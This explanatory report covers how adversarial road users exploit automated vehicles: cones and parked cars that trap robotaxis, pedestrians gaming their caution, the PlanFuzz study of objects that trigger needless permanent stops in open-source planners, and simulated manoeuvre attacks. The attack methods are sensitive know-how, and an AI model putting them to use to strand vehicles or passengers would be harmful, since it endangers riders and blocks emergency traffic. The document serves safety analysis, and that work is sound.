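# Safety assurance for automated vehicles against hostile road users

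## Automated vehicles, safety, security and the hostile road user

An automated vehicle drives through traffic with no human at the controls. Before a company puts such vehicles on public roads, it must show that they are acceptably safe. Engineers call building and checking that demonstration safety assurance. Most of this work concerns accidents, such as those caused by a failed part, heavy rain, or a child who runs out from between parked cars. A smaller, newer part concerns people who deliberately manipulate the vehicle, which they can do without touching its software.

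In Denver in the autumn of 2026, a man repeatedly pulled his Toyota Corolla in front of driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. He then put orange traffic cones around them to stop them moving, and threw eggs at them (Tangermann, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, 2026). He did not hack the taxis, which responded to the car and cones roughly as their developers had designed them to. It is unclear whether safety or security engineers should have accounted for him. Safety engineers look for faults and for situations that a vehicle handles badly, while security engineers look for intruders, and he fits neither category well. He is an adversarial road user, meaning a driver, rider, pedestrian or other automated vehicle that deliberately manipulates an automated vehicle.

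### How an automated vehicle drives, and why it stops

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist" or "cone". Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then compares possible paths and speeds for the vehicle and picks one, and control software converts the choice into steering, braking and acceleration. These steps repeat many times a second. Some developers merge several of them into one learned model, but the division is still useful for locating an attack.

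SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of automation, which has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the vehicle assists and the human drives; according to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE document, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. A Level 3 system drives by itself but can prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human to step in but works only under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system would work anywhere a person could drive. Robotaxis are Level 4, so when someone blocks the road, nobody on board can take the wheel and steer around the obstruction.

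The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only in a geo-fenced city centre. If the ADS malfunctions or the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop.

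A robotaxi with a person standing at its bumper has usually not reached that point. No part has failed, and the vehicle is on a street where it is meant to drive. The planner is yielding, as it would at any crossing, and may keep yielding until the person moves.

An automated vehicle yields for so long because hitting a pedestrian is much worse than waiting unnecessarily. Suppose the planner estimates a probability *p* that a pedestrian will step into the vehicle's path, and assigns a penalty *H* to hitting the pedestrian and *W* to waiting. Driving on makes sense only if *p* × *H* is smaller than *W*, so *p* has to be below *W*/*H*. If a collision counts as a million times worse than a short wait, the vehicle should go only when the chance of a collision is under one in a million. Real planners are more elaborate, but a little doubt is still enough to hold the vehicle, so a person can keep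 it waiting just by leaving it unsure whether they will step out.

Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software as a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, described the same trade-off in an interview carried by NorCal Public Media. He said developers can make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious, but the vehicle may then fail to drive normally even when it is safe to do so. His findings do not come from any robotaxi company's own code, and current robotaxis are not overcautious in every situation. Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes one that crept forward at a stop sign for a better view, and that backed up behind the line after another car had left it stranded in an intersection. Developers can evidently remove some needless hesitation, but few people would want them to remove the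 caution that keeps a vehicle from driving at a person.

### Safety, security and assurance

Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against harm that nobody intends and "security" for protection against harm that an opponent intends. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects definitions of the core safety terms from the main standards. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, though ISO 26262, the oldest of the automotive standards the paper examines, restricts the term to harm that starts with a malfunction. If a fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway, the braking is the hazard, the injuries when a lorry runs into the back of the car are the harm, and the risk depends on how often this would happen and how badly people would be hurt. No vehicle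 is free of risk, so what counts as "unreasonable" depends on what society regards as acceptable.

Two branches of safety engineering, functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), recur throughout the field. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is insufficient, such as a camera that direct sunlight can blind. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, describe functional safety as looking inwards, at the vehicle's own components, and SOTIF as looking outwards, at what its sensors and decision-making can handle on the road. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that turns an insufficiency into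 hazardous behaviour.

The probability half of risk is hard to estimate when attacks are deliberate. Safety engineers can use driving records to estimate how often pedestrians step out or how often the sun sits low over a given road. But people repeat attacks that work. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link the Denver man to at least 30 incidents, and anyone who reads about a trick that works can copy it. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will happen next year. Security engineers tend to ask instead what an attacker could gain, what skill and equipment the attack takes (parking a car in front of a robotaxi takes almost no skill), and how much damage it would do.

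Assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough, based on evidence that someone other than the developer can examine. Its main product is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. Test results alone are not enough, because the developer also has to argue that the tests covered the situations that matter. If the tests left out a type of road user, the omission could go unnoticed at this step.

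Seven documents do most of the work in this area:

- ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles.
- ISO 21448 is the corresponding standard for SOTIF.
- IEEE 2846 sets out which assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users belong in the safety models of automated vehicles.
- ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, and contains a procedure for finding and rating such risks, the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).
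- UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it.
- UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles.
- The UN rules on automated driving, which a United Nations vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), require a safety case and an audited safety management system, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

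### Three routes of attack

Someone who wants to control or disrupt an automated vehicle can go about it by digital compromise, by deception or by interaction.

In a digital compromise, the attacker alters or blocks the vehicle's software, data or messages, including V2X, the radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, infrastructure or networks. In *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour*, Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin (2024) cite earlier work in which a denial-of-service attack (flooding a system with traffic) enabled remote control of brakes, acceleration and steering.

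Deception gives a vehicle's software false information about the world without altering the software itself. For instance, an attacker can cover an obstacle in sound-absorbing material so that ultrasonic sensors do not detect it. Fossa and his co-authors are wary of attributing beliefs to a machine, so they count a vehicle as deceived when an outside agent has intentionally caused its data to diverge from the actual state of affairs.

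An interaction-level attack manipulates an automated vehicle through ordinary road behaviour or objects while the vehicle's sensors, software and messages remain intact. The attacker relies on the vehicle perceiving its surroundings accurately and its software running as the developers intended. For example, when two men stand in front of a robotaxi, it correctly detects them and correctly avoids driving into them. If the attacker works through how another vehicle drives, it is a manoeuvre attack, and if the aim is to make the victim stop or stay stopped, it is a blocking attack. Pulling a car across a robotaxi's path and parking it there is both.

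The distinction matters mostly because the defences differ. Encryption and software updates help against digital compromise. Comparing camera data with radar and lidar data helps against many kinds of deception, since an attacker then has to fool several sensors at once. Neither defence does much about a person standing in the road, because he is really there and better sensors would still detect him.

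Interaction-level attacks are not always easy to separate from attacks on sensors, and the traffic cone is a good example. Tangermann's article on Denver gives two explanations of why cones work: the vehicles treat them as marking no-go zones, and the cones obstruct the cameras. On the first explanation, the vehicle correctly detects a cone on the road, but the cone falsely signals that somebody with authority has closed the lane. On the second, the attacker has interfered with the sensors. Protesters in San Francisco in 2023 put cones on the bonnet, where they might work in either way (Wyoming Public Media, 2023). A reasonable rule is to ask whether the vehicle still has a correct account of the objects around it. By that rule, a cone on the tarmac is an interaction-level attack and a cone over a camera is not, though an outside observer may be unable to tell which mechanism stopped the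 vehicle.

Fossa and colleagues count hostile manoeuvres as deceit too, because the attacker disguises a malicious purpose as ordinary driving. That seems right about the attacker, but the victim's sensors still measure every position and speed correctly, which is probably more important for engineering.

### Motives

A pedestrian who expects an automated vehicle to brake may step out in front of it just to cross the street a few seconds sooner. Fossa and colleagues point out that such a person has no interest in endangering the passengers and bears most of the risk.

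Others are protesting. The San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel promoted a "Week of Cone" in July 2023, while California regulators were considering whether to let the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise expand. The group argued that the vehicles block buses and emergency services, and in a video quoted by Fortune (2023) it told viewers to check that the car was empty first. Rivalry may explain the Denver case, since the man's Corolla is registered to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo. But this is a guess, because nobody has publicly identified him.

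Robbers and harassers, by contrast, target the passenger. KQED reported that two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes five men on e-bikes who surrounded another Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and told the rider to open up. The rider thought they were thieves. The same article describes a man in San Francisco who punched a robotaxi's windows and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot.

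The last motive is to injure people by luring the vehicle into a crash. Fossa and colleagues have shown in simulation that a hostile car could do this to an automated one. This is the most dangerous case, but a simulation is much weaker evidence than the street reports of the other motives.

A harasser, a protester and a tourist checking a map have very different aims, but at first each may look like just a person standing one metre from the bumper. The planner has to choose a response before the person's purpose is clear.

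### Harms

A crash is the harm that safety engineers know best. A vehicle that brakes hard when someone cuts in may be struck from behind, and one that swerves may hit something else.

A stop that avoids a crash can leave a passenger stranded with an attacker. In the San Francisco case, the passengers waited about six minutes, and The Star reports that Waymo's support staff told them the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. A taxi driver would probably have left. In May 2026, in the same city, a robotaxi stayed still after a man grabbed its bumper, while attackers smashed its windows with a rider inside. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* records that the rider reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life.

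Blocked streets affect people who have nothing to do with the vehicle. In Austin, someone closed a whole lane of downtown traffic by putting a cone directly in front of a Waymo, according to Motor1. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a robotaxi that obstructed an ambulance while picking up a passenger. No attacker was involved, but an adversarial road user could cause the same obstruction on purpose. Koopman and Widen note that the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work by August 2023. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had injured a person, but delaying emergency crews is itself a risk.

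Whether such an event counts as a safety problem depends on the definition of safety. In ISO 26262, harm means injury to people. UL 4600 instead uses the term "loss", which includes damage to property and the environment. Koopman and Widen would also include negative effects on society, partly because of robotaxis that stop for safety and then block emergency vehicles.

Lost service is the easiest harm to overlook. Waymo took the Denver vehicles off the road for cleaning after the eggings. Fortune (2025) reported that the company withdrew from downtown Los Angeles during the protests of June 2025, in which people vandalised and burned several of its cars, but continued to operate in the rest of the region.

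## Exploiting a vehicle's caution: stepping out, cutting in and blocking

A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a moving car has to guess whether the driver will stop. Human drivers sometimes don't, so most people wait unless the gap is large or the driver has clearly seen them. If an automated vehicle always yields, people can be much surer that it will stop, and they can exploit this to save a few seconds or to keep the vehicle from moving.

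### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossings with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. It treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both sides at a crossing would like to go first, but a collision is much worse for either than a short wait.

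The table below shows payoffs for the game, using illustrative numbers that are not Millard-Ball's own. A player loses one point for a delay of a few seconds. In a collision, the pedestrian loses 100 points and the driver loses 20. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

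Two of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium people will settle on. Fossa and colleagues, who summarise the argument, say that people also follow traffic rules and unwritten norms, and may behave differently in a busy city centre than in a country village.

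The chance, *r*, that the driver will not stop is mainly what deters the pedestrian. The pedestrian loses an average of 100 × *r* points by crossing and 1 point by waiting, so crossing is the better choice only if *r* is below one in a hundred. A driver does better by yielding to someone already in the road, losing 1 point instead of 20. But drivers may be distracted, drunk, tired or aggressive, and if two in a hundred are, the pedestrian should wait.

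If the pedestrian knows that the vehicle is automated and will always yield, *r* is zero and the right-hand column no longer matters. The pedestrian loses nothing by crossing and loses a point by waiting, so they cross every time, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the vehicle gives way. If 50 people arrive one after another, the vehicle loses 50 points while none of them loses any time.

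A stronger aversion to collisions would not produce this result by itself. If the vehicle lost a million points in a collision instead of 20, the table would still have an equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits and the vehicle goes, because it is safe to drive past someone who reliably waits. The pedestrian wins by stepping out first and knowing what the vehicle will do next. The advantage therefore depends on the vehicles' reputation, which people can learn from the news or, as The Register (2016) notes in its account of the paper, by meeting the vehicles in the street.

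Millard-Ball saw a possible benefit in this. A summary by his university, UC Santa Cruz, says that pedestrians would be able to "act with impunity", which might help cities become more pedestrian-oriented. It also says that this disadvantage would slow automated vehicles in urban traffic and might put people off using them. A robotaxi company and a city planner could reasonably disagree about whether a pedestrian who crosses this way is exploiting the vehicle's caution.

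The game leaves out braking distance. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop even under hard braking, so *r* is not zero for someone who steps out five metres ahead of it, however cautious the planner is. The prediction fits slow streets and visible pedestrians best. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) accounts for timing by measuring the pedestrian's payoff in seconds. A pedestrian who needs about 2.67 seconds to cross compares that with the time the car will take to arrive. A car that slows down near pedestrians takes longer to arrive, which makes crossing more attractive. In the paper's comparison of automated and human-driven cars, the modelled pedestrians made more crossings of one type in front of the automated ones.

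### How people treat automated vehicles

If pedestrians learned to assert priority every time, a vehicle on a busy street might make no progress. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible solution with a real automated vehicle and human subjects. They used Sequential Chicken, a version of the crossing game in which the two sides approach each other in small steps and decide at each one whether to continue or yield. A vehicle that plays this game does not always yield. It accepts a very small risk of a collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close to someone, to reduce delay. This gives pedestrians a reason to let it go first sometimes.

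The model fitted the subjects' behaviour well, but only if they gave surprisingly little weight to avoiding a collision compared with saving time. Soni and Fox suggest that this weight was low because the subjects were also trying to keep the vehicle out of their personal space, which matters less to people than avoiding an impact. The safety conditions probably had an effect too, since the subjects had little reason to fear a real collision. The experiment supports the idea that pedestrians bargain with an automated vehicle roughly as the game predicts, but it does not measure how often people on an ordinary street take advantage of one.

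Bargaining of this kind would also do little to deter a hostile person. The crossing game assumes that the pedestrian wants to cross and dislikes waiting. Someone blocking a vehicle on purpose wants it to stay where it is, and so loses almost nothing by standing in the road. A vehicle that edges forward may persuade a commuter to step back, but a protester or a robber can stay in place, expecting it to stop.

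Drivers take advantage of automated vehicles too. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) cites reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers had "bullied" their vehicles. One Waymo had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers exploited its caution and went first. The drivers in these reports probably only wanted to get ahead. The reports are company anecdotes without rates, and they predate the more assertive driving that reporters have described in recent robotaxis.

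In March 2018, two days after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, someone in a grey Toyota Camry tailgated a Waymo in the same city and tried to force it off the road, according to Phoenix New Times. The account comes from the human driver in the Waymo, and police never found the Camry. This was a manoeuvre attack, but an aggressive driver could do the same to any car, and nothing in the account suggests that the attacker relied on how the automated system would respond.

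### PlanFuzz: stopping a vehicle without blocking its way

Wan and colleagues looked for situations where a vehicle stops even though nothing is in its way. They built PlanFuzz, a testing tool that searches planner software for needless caution an attacker could trigger.

The researchers define "semantic denial of service" as an attack that causes a planner to make an overcautious decision instead of a normal one, so that the vehicle fails to complete its journey or is badly delayed. The attacker sends no malicious data. The planner receives a correct description of the scene but makes the wrong decision. The study covers attacks that cause an emergency or permanent stop and attacks that cause the vehicle to give up a turn or lane change its route requires.

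The attacker may place only common objects, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, other vehicles and pedestrians, which must follow traffic rules and look harmless. Putting a box directly in front of the vehicle does not count, because stopping for it would be correct.

That restriction raises a difficulty. Testers need an oracle, meaning a rule that tells them whether the software's output is wrong. For dangerous driving, a collision will do. A needless stop is harder to recognise, because somebody has to decide that going on would have been safe. PlanFuzz uses rules that the researchers call planning invariants. Each has three parts: a driving scenario, a set of constraints on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner must then keep up. When the vehicle is following a lane, for example, static objects must be entirely off the road, pedestrians must stay off it without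 heading towards the vehicle's path, and other vehicles must be following behind or be irrelevant to the route. In logical form:

(every object in the scene meets the constraint for its type) → not Stop

If all the objects meet their constraints and the planner stops anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. The researchers based the constraints on ordinary driving norms, including those in a drivers' handbook, and made them conservative so that stopping when they are all met is hard to justify.

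The search works like a simple form of evolution:

1. The testers record normal drives in a simulator, in which the vehicle carries out its task without trouble.
2. PlanFuzz adds objects with random positions, types and sizes. It feeds their true properties straight to the planner and bypasses the sensors, so a mistake in perception cannot cause the result.
3. It moves any object that breaks a constraint to the nearest permitted position, and then gives vehicles and pedestrians lawful speeds and paths.
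4. It runs the planner and calculates how close the program came to a decision to stop.
5. It keeps the sets of objects that came closest, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process until the planner breaks the invariant or 100 generations pass without improvement.

The distance in step 4 guides the search, which a simple yes or no could not do. Suppose a planner stops whenever the free width ahead is less than the vehicle's width. The vehicle drives on whether it has 20 centimetres to spare or a metre, but the scene with 20 centimetres is closer to causing a needless stop. PlanFuzz calculates these differences from the comparisons in the planner's program, so it needs the source code.

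Version 5.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, kept a buffer of 0.4 metres from every static object, wherever the object was. An urban lane can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. With an object just outside each edge of such a lane, the planner calculated a usable width of 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres. This was less than the assumed vehicle width of 2.11 metres, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked and stopped the vehicle permanently. Autoware, another open-source system, had a similar flaw and an even larger buffer of 1.2 metres.

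Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and one version of Autoware on 40 recorded drives covering eight driving scenarios. They found nine flaws.

| Driving task | System | What triggered the flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
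| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A vehicle following behind | Lane change abandoned; destination never reached |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction | Apollo | A vehicle or object beyond the obstruction | Permanent stop |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction | Apollo | A static object off the road | Permanent stop |
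| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Crossing at a stop sign | Apollo | A parked bicycle off the road | Permanent stop |

Most of the flaws came from margins set too wide. For example, at a stop sign, Apollo kept a list of road users who had arrived first and waited for each to leave. The list included objects some distance from the lanes, such as parked bicycles, which never leave. However, one of the flaws in passing an obstruction was an ordinary programming error.

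In a comparison on selected drives, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a standard testing tool without PlanFuzz's special features found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. The researchers checked the flaws by hand and found no false alarms. They then ran complete driving systems in simulation, including perception and control. In the Autoware test, the vehicle stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes at the roadside and was still there half an hour later. The researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved.

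These findings come from open-source software as it stood in 2022. The researchers confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also in version 6.0, then the latest, but that is little evidence of how a commercial robotaxi behaves in 2026. The best link to commercial vehicles is a video that Wan and colleagues cite, in which traffic cones that were not blocking the road held up a Waymo for more than ten minutes. The in-car display showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspected a fault in the planner, though Waymo had published no explanation. The vehicle called twice for remote help, which made matters worse. PlanFuzz also depends on hand-written decision rules, which most industrial planners used at the time. Testers could still apply the planning invariants to a learned planner, but they would need another way to guide the search because such a planner has no line of code that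 issues the order to stop.

The study raises the question of whether needless stops are safety or security problems, which matters for the standards. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the stops can happen innocently, such as when somebody dumps rubbish by the road, so they also count as safety problems. The argument for treating them as security problems is that an attacker can trigger them repeatedly and choose the place, such as the road outside a fire station. The researchers also suggested business rivalry as a motive, four years before people speculated about it in Denver.

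Attackers on real streets have mostly used cruder methods than these, such as parking a car across a robotaxi's path. The planner correctly stops because the path really is blocked, so repairing every flaw that PlanFuzz found would not make this attack less effective.

### Cones and trapped passengers

In 2023, San Francisco protesters stopped robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets (Fortune, 2024). The method was cheap, did no lasting damage and was easy to copy from a video. Its success rate is unknown because nobody counted the failed attempts.

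Later incidents in the city were more violent. In February 2024 a crowd destroyed a Waymo. Fortune could not tell whether a celebration had got out of hand or people had set out to attack a robotaxi. In August 2025 prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four incidents in the SoMa district. The SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one count of lesser damage by someone with earlier vandalism convictions. According to Hoodline (2025), the incidents escalated from placing cones on sensors to stamping through windscreens while passengers were inside. These are allegations, and covering a sensor attacks the vehicle's perception rather than exploiting its caution, but the sequence shows how pranks can escalate into attacks that endanger passengers.

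The most detailed passenger account is of an attack in the Marina district late one night in May 2026. It appears to be the attack described earlier, in which a man grabbed the robotaxi's bumper. The story became public in July, when the San Francisco Chronicle interviewed the rider, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) retells it. The rider was in the front passenger seat when two people shattered the windscreen. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

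Waymo refused to give Barmann the vehicle's video of the attack, saying that he had no legal justification for the request. The police recorded the incident as "malicious mischief", and Barmann reports that they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. The company therefore held the best evidence about an attack on its passenger and largely controlled whether anyone else would see it. This also affects what outsiders can learn about such attacks, since most public information comes from passengers, bystanders and police reports.

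In Austin, a cone in front of a Waymo closed a lane, and police eventually made the group around the vehicle move away. Motor1 quotes a woman who said that a man grabbed her phone and injured her finger, and that the police did not take it seriously. Bystanders who film or object can get hurt even if nobody touches the vehicle.

### Denver, autumn 2026

The Denver attacks began after Waymo opened its service there in September 2026. They are the longest series of blocking attacks by one person among these cases. Published accounts differ on some details.

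The reports differ on who counted the incidents. Stumpf attributes the figure of about 30 to the police. A fuller news report, reproduced in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), attributes it to Waymo and says that a company investigator reported seven of the incidents to the police. Tangermann says the man egged Waymos seven times in October alone, which may be the same seven incidents. Most likely, Waymo counted at least 30 attacks and the police have a report on seven, all of which they believe one man carried out. The higher figure is plausible because the vehicles carry cameras, but it comes from the company that was attacked.

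The cones probably made the trap more effective than the man's Toyota alone. A robotaxi behind a parked car may be able to reverse or pull round it, but cones on the other sides block those ways out if the vehicle treats them as a barrier. A human driver could have driven over them.

The reports also describe Waymo's costs differently. Tangermann puts them at roughly $2,000 in total, and the report on Slashdot likewise says the company spent about $2,000 on cleaning. Stumpf writes that it had to pay "up to $2,000 to clean the egged cars", which could be read as a price per car, though nothing in the article says so. The figure is almost certainly a total, since spread over 30 incidents it comes to about $67 each, a believable price for washing off eggs. It leaves out the fares Waymo lost while the cars were out of service, and any delay to passengers or other traffic.

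A spokesman for the Denver District Attorney's Office explained why it had not brought charges: "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo disagrees, citing the cleaning and the lost service. The prosecutors' view is provisional, as the spokesman also said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. He focused on what the eggs did to the cars, but from an engineering point of view, trapping the vehicle was the more important act. Trapping a vehicle leaves no mark on it, and which offence it might be depends on the law on obstruction.

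### Obeying people who direct traffic

A parked car or a cone can only stop or delay a vehicle, but a person directing traffic can also signal it to go, which gives an attacker another way to exploit it.

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One concerned intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the robotaxis had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that each recall appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that the recall followed a collision, which happened after a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily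 obstructed the officer. The two accounts suggest that the vehicle stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer and moved off as if the instruction had lapsed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

Although the cause was innocent, the repair also affects how easily someone could deliberately manipulate the vehicle. A vehicle that responds more reliably to hand signals is safer around real officers, but it is also easier for an impostor to control unless it can tell who is entitled to give those signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what would happen if someone who was not a police officer directed traffic and waved the vehicle through a red light. He gives no case of this happening, so it remains a feared attack. It resembles the cone on the tarmac because the vehicle would correctly detect a person with a raised arm and be wrong only about that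 person's authority.

A vehicle could not rely on uniforms to decide whose directions to follow, because people without one often direct traffic for good reasons, including road workers and bystanders after a crash. In September 2026 a driverless Waymo strayed into a Denver farmers' market, and market staff guided it back to the street, according to WGAU's *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (2026). It is unclear whether the vehicle responded to their gestures or a remote worker helped. Either way, a rule that robotaxis should ignore everyone except police officers would have prevented the vehicle from responding sensibly to the staff's gestures.

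Waymo's other recall shows the opposite error. Its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, by the company's count in Rivers. Another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic across a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Nobody reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane incidents, but California banned the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways. Waymo is already under pressure to make its vehicles respect real closures more, so it cannot simply make them less sensitive to cones and closures to defeat people like the man in Denver.

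### Crashes and gridlock

The harms in these street cases are mostly fear, damaged vehicles, blocked lanes and lost service. The injuries are minor: a possible cut from broken glass in the May 2026 attack and the hurt finger in Austin. The record does not yet include a rear-end crash caused by someone making a robotaxi brake suddenly, which is the crash safety engineers would worry about most.

Each part of that sequence has happened without an attacker. In August 2026 a human driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited the driver for following too closely. Westword reports that in two of the three fatal collisions involving Waymos, human drivers struck empty robotaxis from behind, one in standstill traffic and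 the other as it slowed to turn. These cases show that a robotaxi can behave lawfully and still be part of a fatal crash, which an adversarial road user might cause by stepping out at the wrong moment. Human drivers also run into the backs of ordinary cars, so the cases are not evidence that automated vehicles are unusually exposed.

Gridlock, too, has so far happened mostly without hostile intent. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos could not get through intersections with failed signals and held up traffic. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis stalled in the city's traffic lanes after the fireworks. Barmann quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that they blocked key streets, "bringing traffic to a standstill". Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo, which replied that it had handled other large events successfully.

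An attacker could try to produce the same effect by summoning many robotaxis to one street. Hoodline covers a 2025 prank near Coit Tower in San Francisco that its creator presented as a denial-of-service attack on Waymo. This is weak evidence that mass hailing is a threat, because it was a single prank and the coverage does not establish that it delayed an emergency vehicle or hurt anyone. Mass hailing also works through the booking system, so the cars would still go to the chosen street even if their planner drove perfectly.

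## Attacks made only of driving manoeuvres

The street attacks on robotaxis have mostly made vehicles stop or stay stopped. A hostile driver could instead manoeuvre so that a moving automated vehicle's own responses lead it into danger. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks since 2023, almost entirely in simulators.

### Indirect control

Fossa and colleagues call this an interaction attack. An attacker who knows how a driving system responds to other vehicles can use those responses to control, within limits, what it does. For example, if a vehicle always slows down when a car merges ahead of it, the attacker can slow it down by merging ahead. A single response gives the attacker only brief influence, as when a pedestrian steps out to make a vehicle yield. Fossa and colleagues consider a longer sequence, in which each reaction puts the victim in position for the next until it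 has no safe way out.

They use the term only for attacks by one automated vehicle on another, so it is narrower than "interaction-level attack", which also covers pedestrians and traffic cones. A human driver could attempt most of the same manoeuvres, though less precisely.

The idea goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In a 1961 essay, he wrote that if a chess-playing machine always followed the same strategy, an expert opponent would soon work it out and win consistently. He saw something similar in a fight between a mongoose and a snake. The snake makes single strikes, while the mongoose makes a series of feints that draw the snake into a bad position, and then bites. An automated vehicle with fixed responses is in roughly the snake's position. Wiener's chess machine could protect itself by learning from earlier games and varying its play, but a vehicle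 has less freedom to do this because other road users need to be able to predict its behaviour.

Nikitas, Parkinson and Vallati (2022), in *The Deceitful Connected and Autonomous Vehicle*, had already described vehicles that deceive the traffic network for selfish or malicious purposes. They list eight kinds of deceitful behaviour, but illustrate them with attacks on data and communications, such as flooding and spoofing. Fossa and colleagues extend the idea to driving itself. They suggest that interaction attacks may belong under "target conditioning", in which an attacker repeats a normal pattern until the target expects it and then does something else. This describes a feint well, but fits their simulated attack less well, because there the attacker stays beside the victim throughout. *Decision Making Under Deception at Intersections* covers both false messages and unpredictable driving.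 It models deception as a strategic choice in a Bayesian game, in which the players are uncertain about one another.

### The overtaking case

Fossa and colleagues tested their idea in a small simulation of two automated vehicles on a straight road with one lane in each direction. Vehicle B comes up behind vehicle A and pulls into the oncoming lane to overtake. A then tries to stay alongside B so that B has no room to return to its lane in front of A or behind it.

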